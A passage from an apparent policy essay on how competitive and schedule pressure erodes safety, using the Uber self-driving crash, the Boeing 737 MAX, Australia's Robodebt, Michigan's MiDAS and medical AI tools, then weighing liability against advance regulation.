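With two teams and μ at 2, both teams take full precautions if the winner would lose the whole prize in a disaster. If the winner would lose 80 percent of it, the level of precautions, s, falls to 0.75. If the winner would lose half, the teams take no precautions, even though half the prize may be a great deal of money.

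Developers are also most tempted to cut corners when the end of the race looks close. *To regulate or not* (2019) models development as a series of steps, in which safe developers spend more and move more slowly, while unsafe ones risk a setback. If each unsafe step carried a 10 percent chance of a setback that put the developer out of the race, an unsafe developer would have a 73 percent chance of getting through three steps, but only a 12 percent chance of getting through 20.

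*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if being first brings a large enough advantage, competitors will deploy early however large the shared catastrophe might be. This could happen because holding back won't protect a company from the disaster if a rival is about to release an equally dangerous system. The size of the disaster then stops affecting the company's choice. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue instead that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

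Much of this disagreement depends on whether one competitor's restraint makes the disaster less likely. For cars and aircraft it clearly does, because a company that keeps an unsafe car off the road prevents the crashes that car would have caused, whatever its rivals do. "Someone else would have done it" is therefore a much weaker excuse for a robotaxi company than for a developer in the kind of race *Strategic Preemption* describes.

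### Pressures inside an organisation

Apart from competition, one common reason companies ignore dangers they could fix cheaply is that managers promise a release date before anyone has worked out which safety tests the system needs. Testing usually comes last, so every earlier delay shortens it. Suppose a one-year project allows nine months for development and three for testing. If development takes 20 percent longer than planned, testing loses 60 percent of its time. A team that planned 3,000 trials can then run only 1,200. If no trial fails, the team can show a failure rate below 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 1,000. AI companies face the same time pressure when they decide how long to test a model before launch.

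The sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how an organisation can gradually come to accept a danger. It is a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. On several earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The design did not allow for such damage, but the shuttles kept coming back safely, so engineers and managers came to accept it as normal. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters warned that cold weather could stop the seals from working. By then NASA had years of recorded decisions that damage to the seals was tolerable. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It doesn't require anyone to knowingly take a huge risk, because each decision goes only slightly further than the last.

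The mistake is partly statistical. Before *Challenger* broke apart, the shuttle had flown 24 times without a disaster. By the 3 / F rule, this record showed only that the chance of disaster was below about one in eight per flight.

Someone has to keep taking warnings seriously, and this is harder for safety staff who report to the manager responsible for the schedule. Every time they object, they are asking their boss to miss a target. They may object less often, or the boss may not pass their objections on.

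### The Uber crash

On the night of March 18, 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash from the car's data.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
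|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternately | Travelling along the next lane, or not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Not moving, partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
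| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough. But whenever the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

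When the software finally predicted a collision, avoiding it would have required braking harder than Uber allowed. Uber had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared, about 0.7 g, and added a one-second delay in emergencies because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the software checked the hazard again or the safety driver could take over, but the car gave the driver no warning. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the crash entirely. By then it couldn't, so the car began to slow gently and hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour. Braking at the limit as soon as the software recognised the emergency would have cut the speed to about 18 miles per hour, ignoring the time the brakes take to build up force.

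Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because Uber and Volvo both considered it incompatible with Uber's software. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no mechanism for prioritising one system's commands if they conflicted with the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its braking system switched on and its sensors working. The simulated car missed her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three.

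This left the safety driver, who looked down for five of the last six seconds while a phone streamed a television show. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause and estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. It also blamed Uber's safety culture. The company already had evidence that its safety drivers' attention wandered. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking its phone rules. Its cars had cameras pointed at the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

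Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each self-driving test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person with a tablet, and said this change allowed it to run more cars. It had no safety division, and the head of operations was also the safety manager.

By the night of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Safety drivers told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for this. As long as the drivers handled these crossings, the gap in the software did no visible harm. This fits Vaughan's account well, although Uber may simply have put off fixing the gap.

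### Did haste cause the crash?

Uber's software would probably have had faults however slowly the company developed it. The NTSB expected a system under development to make mistakes, and mainly criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against them.

The case for blaming haste rests on how quickly Uber added the missing safeguards after the crash. It stopped testing the next day and resumed nine months later with two people in each car and a camera system that sounded a chime when the driver looked away. It changed the frequency of its own radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. It removed the one-second delay, let the software brake hard even when that would only soften a crash, and programmed it to expect people to cross anywhere. It also set up a safety department separate from the development and testing teams. In Uber's simulation, software from September 2018 recognised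 Herzberg 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

Uber's simulation and its report on false alarms are weaker evidence than they look. Uber had studied the crash closely before it ran the simulation. It reported no increase in false alarms without the one-second delay, but its cars were now driving at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from up to 45, and on a one-mile loop. Removing the delay at the old speed might have caused other crashes.

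Removing the second crew member is a stronger example, because Uber had employed one until a few months earlier and needed no new technology to keep doing so. That person's main job was to take notes, but few safety drivers would watch television next to a colleague. Poor engineering made the car dangerous, and Uber, wanting to run more cars, removed someone who might well have prevented Herzberg's death.

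### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing built the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than the previous 737's and sat in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, MCAS pushed the nose down and could do so again after the pilots corrected it.

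The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, MCAS, wrongly pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before it crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. It did so four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. The Lion Air aircraft had nearly crashed the day before with the same faulty sensor. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut the power to the stabiliser. The captain did not record this fix in the maintenance log, so the next crew had to diagnose the problem themselves.

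Pilots could recover if they understood what was wrong, but Boeing had strong financial reasons not to train them to do so. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing agreed in 2011 to cut the price of each aircraft it sold to Southwest Airlines by at least $1 million if the Federal Aviation Administration required simulator training for pilots moving from the older 737. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and could buy another 191, so the agreement could have cost Boeing $391 million or more.

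Boeing made avoiding simulator training a design objective. In 2013, managers rejected a backup airspeed indicator partly because it might lead to such training. The same year, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might have a "greater certification and training impact". In July 2014, two years before the FAA decided, Boeing announced that no simulator course would be necessary. The FAA approved computer-based training that took about two hours.

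The FAA authorises some Boeing engineers to check designs on its behalf. At least four of them knew about a flight simulator test in November 2012 in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. The committee found no evidence that any of the four told the FAA, and Boeing said it had no duty to share the finding.

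In 2015, an engineer who worked on the FAA's behalf asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In 2016, Boeing surveyed the engineers in this role. Of those who replied, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent feared consequences if they reported it.

In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. It did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if the system failed, and continued to rely on the analysis of the weaker version. Within hours of approving the change, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

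### Would more time have saved the MAX?

The committee blamed cost and schedule pressure, among other things. Boeing cut 2,000 hours of testing on the aircraft's electronics in 2012 to save money. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room. The chief project engineer received stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule. He told the committee that he had approved the 2016 redesign without knowing that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly.

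The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The report's judgments about motive therefore warrant some caution, but the most damaging evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, test records and contracts.

The best argument that poor engineering was to blame is that the aircraft already had two sensors, so no deadline forced Boeing to use only one. In a summary, the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) describes the single-sensor design as contrary to long-standing engineering principles and an FAA requirement, although Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the aircraft complied with the rules.

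Boeing also had plenty of time, with more than four years between the simulator test and the FAA's approval in March 2017. An extra year would have helped only if Boeing had used it to repeat the failure analysis, and the results might have led to the simulator training it was trying to avoid. The goal of avoiding that training was probably more harmful than the schedule, because it gave Boeing a reason not to draw attention to MCAS however long the project took. Time pressure probably mattered more to the 2016 redesign, which came only a year before approval.

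Haste is easier to blame for the second crash. In December 2018, after the first one, the FAA estimated that without a fix the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, killing more than 2,900 people. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. If 15 crashes were spread evenly over 30 years, the chance of at least one in any six months would be about 22 percent. The risk was lower at first because the fleet was still small. Even so, the FAA could have grounded the aircraft until Boeing fixed MCAS, but it grounded them only after the Ethiopian crash, three months after the estimate.

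Avoiding simulator training was a bad bet even for Boeing. *Boeing crashes were the "horrific culmination" of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020) puts the company's losses in the billions of dollars. If they came to $10 billion, saving $391 million was worthwhile only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 4 percent. The head of Koopman's imaginary start-up could expect to pay a few million dollars for a death, but Boeing had far more to lose and took the risk anyway. The threat of a large loss does little to prevent such decisions if managers reward people for keeping to schedule and bad news never reaches whoever approves the design.

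### Evidence beyond the two cases

These cases show how pressure can lead to harm but not how often it does. Investigators look for signs of haste after a crash, and hardly anyone studies rushed projects that turned out well. Many companies that never had a disaster may also have had countdown clocks. The 39 percent in Boeing's survey also means little without a figure from a company with a better record.

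The FDA's deadlines for reviewing new drugs provide better evidence about time pressure than a crash investigation can, because researchers can compare rushed approvals with unhurried ones, including approvals of drugs that caused no trouble. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter et al., 2008) found that approvals bunched up in the last two months before the deadline. Companies later withdrew these drugs for safety reasons several times as often as drugs approved at other times. The FDA disputed the data, and there were few withdrawals in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Difficult applications may also take longer to review, so some of these drugs may have been riskier regardless of the deadline.

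Clear examples of companies that gained by waiting are also hard to find, because nobody can identify the accidents that waiting prevented. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, may be one. In 2013, it let employees try a system that drove on highways while they supervised it. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, told reporters in 2017 that cameras had recorded them napping, putting on makeup and using their phones. Google dropped the product and worked on cars that would not need a person to take over.

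The same kind of inattention contributed to Herzberg's death five years later. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, the year Uber agreed to hand its self-driving division to Aurora. Waymo's patience probably helped, but the company also had Alphabet's money, and few start-ups could survive seven years without a product.

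## What happens when the system decides about people's benefits or care?

Uber stopped testing the day after its self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg. Mistakes in a benefits program rarely cause an event that public. Each person harmed gets a letter that looks like any other official decision, and many assume it is correct. Officials learn of errors mostly through appeals, so they can badly underestimate how many there are. Suppose a program sends out 100,000 false debt notices, 5 percent of the recipients appeal, and 80 percent of the appeals succeed. The agency cancels 4,000 debts, and the other 96,000 still appear valid.

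An agency that launches an automated system early to save on staff may remove the people who would have noticed its errors. It may also leave anyone accused of wrongdoing to prove that the software is wrong.

### How Robodebt invented debts

Income support in Australia depends on what a person earns each fortnight, but employers may report earnings to the tax office as a single figure for the year. The Department of Human Services had long compared the two sets of records. It picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, and an officer checked each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, got details from the employer.

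In 2015 the department began automating this work in a scheme later known as Robodebt. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces the report's overview. When the records disagreed, the department told people to go online and explain. If they didn't reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often the whole year. If the averaged income would have ruled out any benefit they had received, the software treated that benefit as a debt, usually with a 10 percent penalty.

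Suppose a benefit pays $600 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar a person earns above $150 in that fortnight. (The real rules were more complicated.) Someone earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses the job, and spends the other 13 fortnights on the benefit, correctly reporting no earnings.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight while on the benefit | $0 | $26,000 ÷ 26 = $1,000 |
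| Benefit due per fortnight | $600 | $600 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $150) = $175 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | $7,800 | $2,275 |
| Benefit paid | $7,800 | $7,800 |
| Debt | $0 | $5,525 |

With the penalty, this person owes about $6,078 even though they followed the rules. Deanna Amato, whose court case helped end the scheme, was in much the same position. She had worked full-time for the first half of the financial year and then claimed a student payment for the second.

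For anyone who reported honestly, the false debt is

D = Σ [b(yₜ) − b(Y/26)]

where the sum covers the fortnights on benefits, yₜ is what the person earned in fortnight t, Y is the year's total, and b(y) is the benefit due on earnings of y. D is zero for someone who earned the same amount every fortnight, but hardly anyone did. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford analysed the government's data for the commission and summarised the results in Austaxpolicy. Among people who had earnings, the share with a stable income over the year was below 3 percent for youth payments and at most about 10 percent for any payment studied. More than 80 percent of those with variable incomes had periods when their earnings were over $200 a fortnight away from their average.

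People could escape the debt by proving what they had earned, sometimes more than five years earlier. The department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had gone out of business, and some letters went to old addresses.

### Why did it last four years?

The government expected the package that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. About $1.1 billion of that was to come from 866,857 reviews, or roughly $1,270 each, which left little to spend on checking. After the full launch in September 2016, the department sent out 20,000 notices a week, as many as its officers used to review in a year. If a proper review takes two hours, checking them all would have required more than 1,000 full-time staff. The department instead left the compliance division's phone number off its letters and told officers to send people back to the website.

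The release was nominally staged, with pilots in 2015 and a limited launch to about 1,000 people in 2016, but nobody properly evaluated the pilots. Only about 40 percent of people in the pilots had made contact, so the commission concluded that at full scale, 60 percent of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system.

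Officials also had repeated warnings that the scheme was unlawful.

| When | Warning | What officials did |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not fit the law | Sent Cabinet a proposal that did not mention averaging and said no new law was needed |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | News reports described false debts and a young man's suicide | Defended the scheme and attacked its critics |
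| Early 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, asked whether averaging was legal | Gave a false explanation of why the 2014 advice no longer applied |
| Several occasions | Members of an appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Recalculated the debts in those cases and kept averaging in all the others |
| August 2018 | Outside solicitors drafted advice that the method was not permissible | Never had the advice finalised |
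| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, said averaging alone could not prove a debt | Ended the practice two months later |

In a 2017 report, the Ombudsman said the system raised accurate debts based on the available information. This made matters worse, because ministers then cited the report against people who complained. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by intentionally misleading officials preparing the Cabinet proposal and the other by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It cleared the other four of corrupt conduct. It referred nobody for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

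Haste explains some of this. *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* (Macdonald, 2023) describes a manager who had reservations about the lack of testing with legal and outside experts but felt under time pressure to go ahead. The department launched the website with known faults and put off testing its screens with users until 2017. But another year of development would not have made averaging lawful. Parliament would have had to change retrospectively what people had been entitled to. It might well have refused, so officials had a reason to avoid the legal question however much time they had, as Boeing did with simulator training.

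Waiting would also have cost little, because a government that delays collecting a debt can usually collect it later. Even if people had owed the whole $1.7 billion, delaying collection for a year at 4 percent interest would have cost $68 million.

### What the victims got

Beach (2026), the judge who approved the latest settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts claimed from about 433,000 people at $1.763 billion or more. The government collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly $2,000 each. It later refunded the money and cancelled the unpaid debts.

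An initial class action settlement in 2021 added $112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents that the victims' lawyers had not seen, some of which suggested that officials knew the scheme was unlawful or didn't care whether it was. This led to a new settlement, which the court approved on June 23, 2026. About 125,000 registered claimants will share $475 million, and the government will pay up to $73.5 million more for legal and administrative costs.

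Robodebt claimants can take a fixed payment or ask for an individual assessment. The fixed payment is $1,750 for most people who lost money to a false debt, and $1,000 for others who can show that the debt harmed them. An individual assessment can lead to a payment of up to $50,000 for psychiatric illness, and more where the government's conduct made the harm worse. People who became mentally ill after the death of a partner or relative can also claim if a Robodebt contributed to the death. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, fixed payments are expected between October 2026 and March 2027. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

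SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Robodebt cost the government more than $2.4 billion in total. That is almost exactly the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so most of it seems to be money the government never had a right to. The settlements come to about $660 million, nearly ten times the $68 million that a year's delay would have cost.

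Even if every registered claimant had a false debt, fewer than a third of the people with false debts registered. Some of the rest may have decided that $1,000 was not worth the trouble. Others may have missed the notice, as people had missed the original letters.

### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan made a similar mistake before Australia did. In October 2013, its unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by comparing claims with employers' records. The system sometimes spread a worker's earnings evenly over three months, so a person who had truthfully reported a week without pay could appear to have lied. It sent suspects a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer used, and found them guilty of fraud if they did not answer within ten days. The penalty could be four times the disputed amount, and the state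 could take it from wages and tax refunds.

The agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone in 2015 and later reviewed the old cases. Robert Charette's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) reports that the software alone had accused people of fraud in 40,195 cases, and that 85 percent of those findings were wrong. The better-known figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier review of about 22,000 of the cases.

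In *Cahoo v SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let the accused proceed with a claim that agency officials had denied them due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing before the state takes someone's property. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) that people could sue the state itself for money over such violations. Michigan agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year, nine years after it switched the system on.

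### A hospital alarm that missed most cases

Mistakes about care can be even harder to see. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, kills many hospital patients, and early treatment helps. Epic, a large American medical records software company, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis and could alert staff. If the model missed a case, doctors saw only a patient who had got worse, as patients with sepsis often do.

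Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's sepsis prediction model when Andrew Wong and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). They compared the model's scores with what later happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, the model caught 843 of these cases (33 percent) and missed 1,709. It would have set off alerts in 6,971 stays, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. When comparing a randomly chosen patient with sepsis to one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63 percent of the time, below the 76 to 83 percent Epic had reported.

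Epic overhauled the model in 2022, adopting a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. A later Michigan study by Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) helps explain the original problem. On the same kind of comparison, the model scored 87 percent when the researchers counted its predictions throughout a stay, but 62 percent when they counted only those made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. Before doctors had ordered a blood culture, it did barely better than chance. Much of its apparent skill may have come from data that reflected doctors' existing concern about the patient.

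These results cover only the older version, but they show that a hospital can check a model like this with little work. The researchers needed only the scores and the patients' records, which any hospital could have compared before it relied on the alerts.

### The dispute over nH Predict

UnitedHealth, America's largest health insurer, owns a company that used a tool called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in places such as nursing homes after leaving hospital. The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care for people in Medicare Advantage, the private version of public insurance for older Americans. UnitedHealth says the tool only guides care planning and that its medical directors decide coverage under Medicare's rules.

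In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed most of the claims, largely because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed two contract-based claims to continue. Those two rely on insurance documents promising that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The judge did not rule on how UnitedHealth used the tool or how accurate it was.

News coverage often repeats the lawsuit's allegation that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate. That figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, according to the lawsuit. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. We would know nothing about the other 99,800 denials, so the true error rate could be almost anything. Michigan's figure is much stronger evidence because the agency reviewed cases whether or not anyone had appealed.

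A Senate subcommittee's staff found in 2024 that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay had risen from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews during those years. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that nH Predict caused the rise, and the rates don't show how many denials were wrong.

### Does human review work?

Many proposals, including the EU's rules for high-risk AI, rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. Michigan's records provide a rough test of this. Staff had some part in 22,589 fraud findings, and 44 percent of those were wrong, compared with 85 percent of the findings the software made alone. Nobody assigned the cases at random, so the ones staff saw may have differed from the rest. If staff involvement caused the improvement, it prevented about half the errors but still left nearly 10,000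 false accusations.

Experts can also defer to a machine when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. When the rating was right, the radiologists were right about 80 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 percent of the time, and the most experienced 45 percent.

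A child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had better results when a technical fault caused its software to show wrong risk scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. Staff did not know about the fault, but they could compare the score with the caller's account and other records.

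Human review therefore seems to work best when reviewers have evidence of their own and are allowed to act on it. The Robodebt whistleblower quoted by Self Employed Australia said staff were not allowed to check the system's results against evidence people had already provided. The news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at UnitedHealth set staff a target of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. If the report is accurate, staff may have handled each case without much freedom to disagree with the algorithm.

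Staff also need enough time. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland. They sent sepsis warnings from Epic's software to emergency doctors and pharmacists for some patients and hid them for others. When staff saw the warnings, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3 hours when the warnings were hidden. This suggests that an imperfect alert can help when somebody has the job of responding to it.

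### What people prefer

People generally like the idea of a human decision-maker. In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) asked each of 777 Americans to rate how acceptable it would be for employees or an automated system to make one of four decisions.

| Decision | Found employees acceptable | Found an automated system acceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 75.8% | 44.3% |
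| Mortgage interest rate | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| Length of prison sentence | 45.7% | 32.9% |
| Medical insurance premium | 49% | 48% |

The preference for people was statistically significant in every case except insurance. Participants said a person could consider circumstances missing from the data, such as why someone had once fallen behind on payments. They also worried about human prejudice, moods and pressure to meet quotas, and many thought software would be faster and more consistent.

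When participants had to choose between an accurate system and an unbiased one, 68 to 80 percent favoured accuracy, depending on the decision. This may be weak evidence of how people view real discrimination, because the example of bias was a system that favoured brunettes. The scenarios were also hypothetical, none concerned public benefits, and the researchers did not know which decisions participants had faced themselves. The insurance question was about the price of cover, so it doesn't show that patients would accept software ending their care.

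The study is a good reason to offer people a human decision, but it doesn't show that the decision will be better. Someone who asks for a person probably imagines one who will listen and can change the result, and many agencies don't provide that.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

| Safeguard | What it could have caught | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel running (silent running alongside staff) | Averaging errors and missed sepsis | Nobody compares the answers |
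| Legal sign-off | Robodebt's lack of a legal basis | Officials hide or shelve the advice |
| Human review | Many of Michigan's false accusations | Reviewers lack time, evidence or authority |
| Notice and appeal | Errors in individual cases | Few people appeal, and the agency ignores the pattern |
| Power to halt | Harm that continues after warnings | The people who hold the power depend on the agency for information |

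The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the papers sent to ministers include any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation, along with a statement of whether the government's own solicitor agrees with it. This would have made it much harder to leave out such advice, as happened in 2015. The commission also wanted agencies to explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms. The Australian Government accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle.

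Appeals are necessary, but they are a poor main defence against wrong decisions. They begin after the harm, and they are hardest for people who may be ill, poor or unable to use the website. An agency can also settle each successful appeal while continuing to treat everyone else the same way, as the Australian department did. The commission's proposal to publish important tribunal decisions would make that harder to hide. A better rule would require the agency to check every similar case for the same error as soon as one appeal exposes it.

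The commission suggested an independent body to monitor and audit automated decisions, but the recommendation does not mention a power to stop them. Robodebt shows why that power matters. Its critics had identified the main fault by early 2017, but the debts continued until late 2019. The case for pausing is also stronger here than for a robotaxi fleet, because stopping a fleet sends people back to driving, and some of them crash. If automatic debt notices stop, officers can go back to checking the most suspicious files, and the government gets some of its money later. Pausing benefit payments would be much more dangerous, so an agency should be able to stop the debt notices without stopping the payments.

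Whoever holds power over the system needs an early, independent measure of its error rate, which running it alongside the existing process can provide. If 60 percent of a scheme's debts are wrong, a random sample of 20 has about a 0.2 percent chance of containing five or fewer errors. At two hours a file, one officer could have checked 20 Robodebt cases in a week.

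## What does the law require before and after release?

Nobody outside the Australian government had to approve Robodebt before it began, and most of the compensation is arriving years after it ended. Rules that apply before release can stop a dangerous system from hurting anyone, but they can also hold back a good one. If the law relies on liability instead, the company decides when to release the system.

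### Rules in advance or payment afterwards?

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) names four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. The first is who knows more about the risk. A company that understands its product can choose the cheapest effective precautions, and liability leaves it free to do so, while a rule written by someone who knows less may require the wrong ones. The second and third are whether the company can pay for the harm it causes and whether its victims are likely to sue, since liability depends on both. The fourth is administrative cost. A regulator has to check careful and careless companies alike, while courts get involved only after an injury.

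Suppose a company could release a system now or keep testing it. Each month of testing costs $1 million, and an accident would do $20 million of harm.

| Months of extra testing | Cost of testing | Chance of an accident | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 40% | $8.0m | $8.0m |
| 1 | $1m | 25% | $5.0m | $6.0m |
| 2 | $2m | 16% | $3.2m | $5.2m |
| 3 | $3m | 12% | $2.4m | $5.4m |

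The total is lowest with two months of testing. A company that has to pay for all the harm bears that whole total, so it will test for two months without anyone ordering it to. A regulator could order the same delay only if it knew the chances of an accident.

But if the company has only $10 million, or victims sue only half the time, its expected payments halve, and one month of testing is then cheapest for it. If it expects to pay for only a quarter of the harm, immediate release is cheapest. In a later survey, *liability for accidents*, Shavell (2008) explains that courts can correct for missing lawsuits by raising damages. If victims succeed with probability q, each victim who wins should receive 1/q times the harm. Higher damages don't help when the company can't pay them, so lawmakers may instead require it to hold minimum assets, or regulate its safety directly.

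Applied to automated systems, Shavell's considerations point in different directions:

| | Driverless car | Benefits decision | General-purpose AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows most about the risk? | The company | The agency, if it checks | The developer, but it can't foresee every use |
| Can whoever caused the harm pay? | A large company can, a start-up may not | A government can | Not after a catastrophe |
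| Will victims sue? | Often, because a crash is obvious | Rarely, because many don't know the decision was wrong | Often not, because the harm is hard to trace |

Liability is therefore best suited to driverless cars, although the company's control of the crash data can make it harder to sue. It is least suited to benefits decisions because, as Shavell points out, victims won't sue if a case costs more than they lost, even when a very cheap precaution would have prevented the harm. The average Robodebt victim lost too little to justify an individual lawsuit. Victims can share the cost through a class action, but only after somebody discovers the error their cases have in common.

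Lawsuits are also expensive. Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to at least a dollar for every dollar that victims receive. Insurance could compensate people more cheaply, so the main reason to have liability is that it makes companies more careful.

### Medical devices approved by comparison

The FDA reviews most AI medical devices before they go on sale, but it doesn't usually require the kind of trials it requires for new drugs. Under the 510(k) procedure, the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one, which may have reached the market by the same kind of comparison. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, argue that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of devices this way.

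In a count that runs to December 2025, they found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357 devices, and only three that tested outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. Testing such outcomes is a demanding standard, because most of the devices help to read medical images, and software that measures a tumour accurately may be useful before anyone has shown that it saves lives. The search also relied partly on links in the FDA's summaries, so it may have missed some trials. But many devices lack even weaker evidence. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that makers had reported clinical performance studies for about half of the devices at approval, and had stated for another quarter that nobody had done one.

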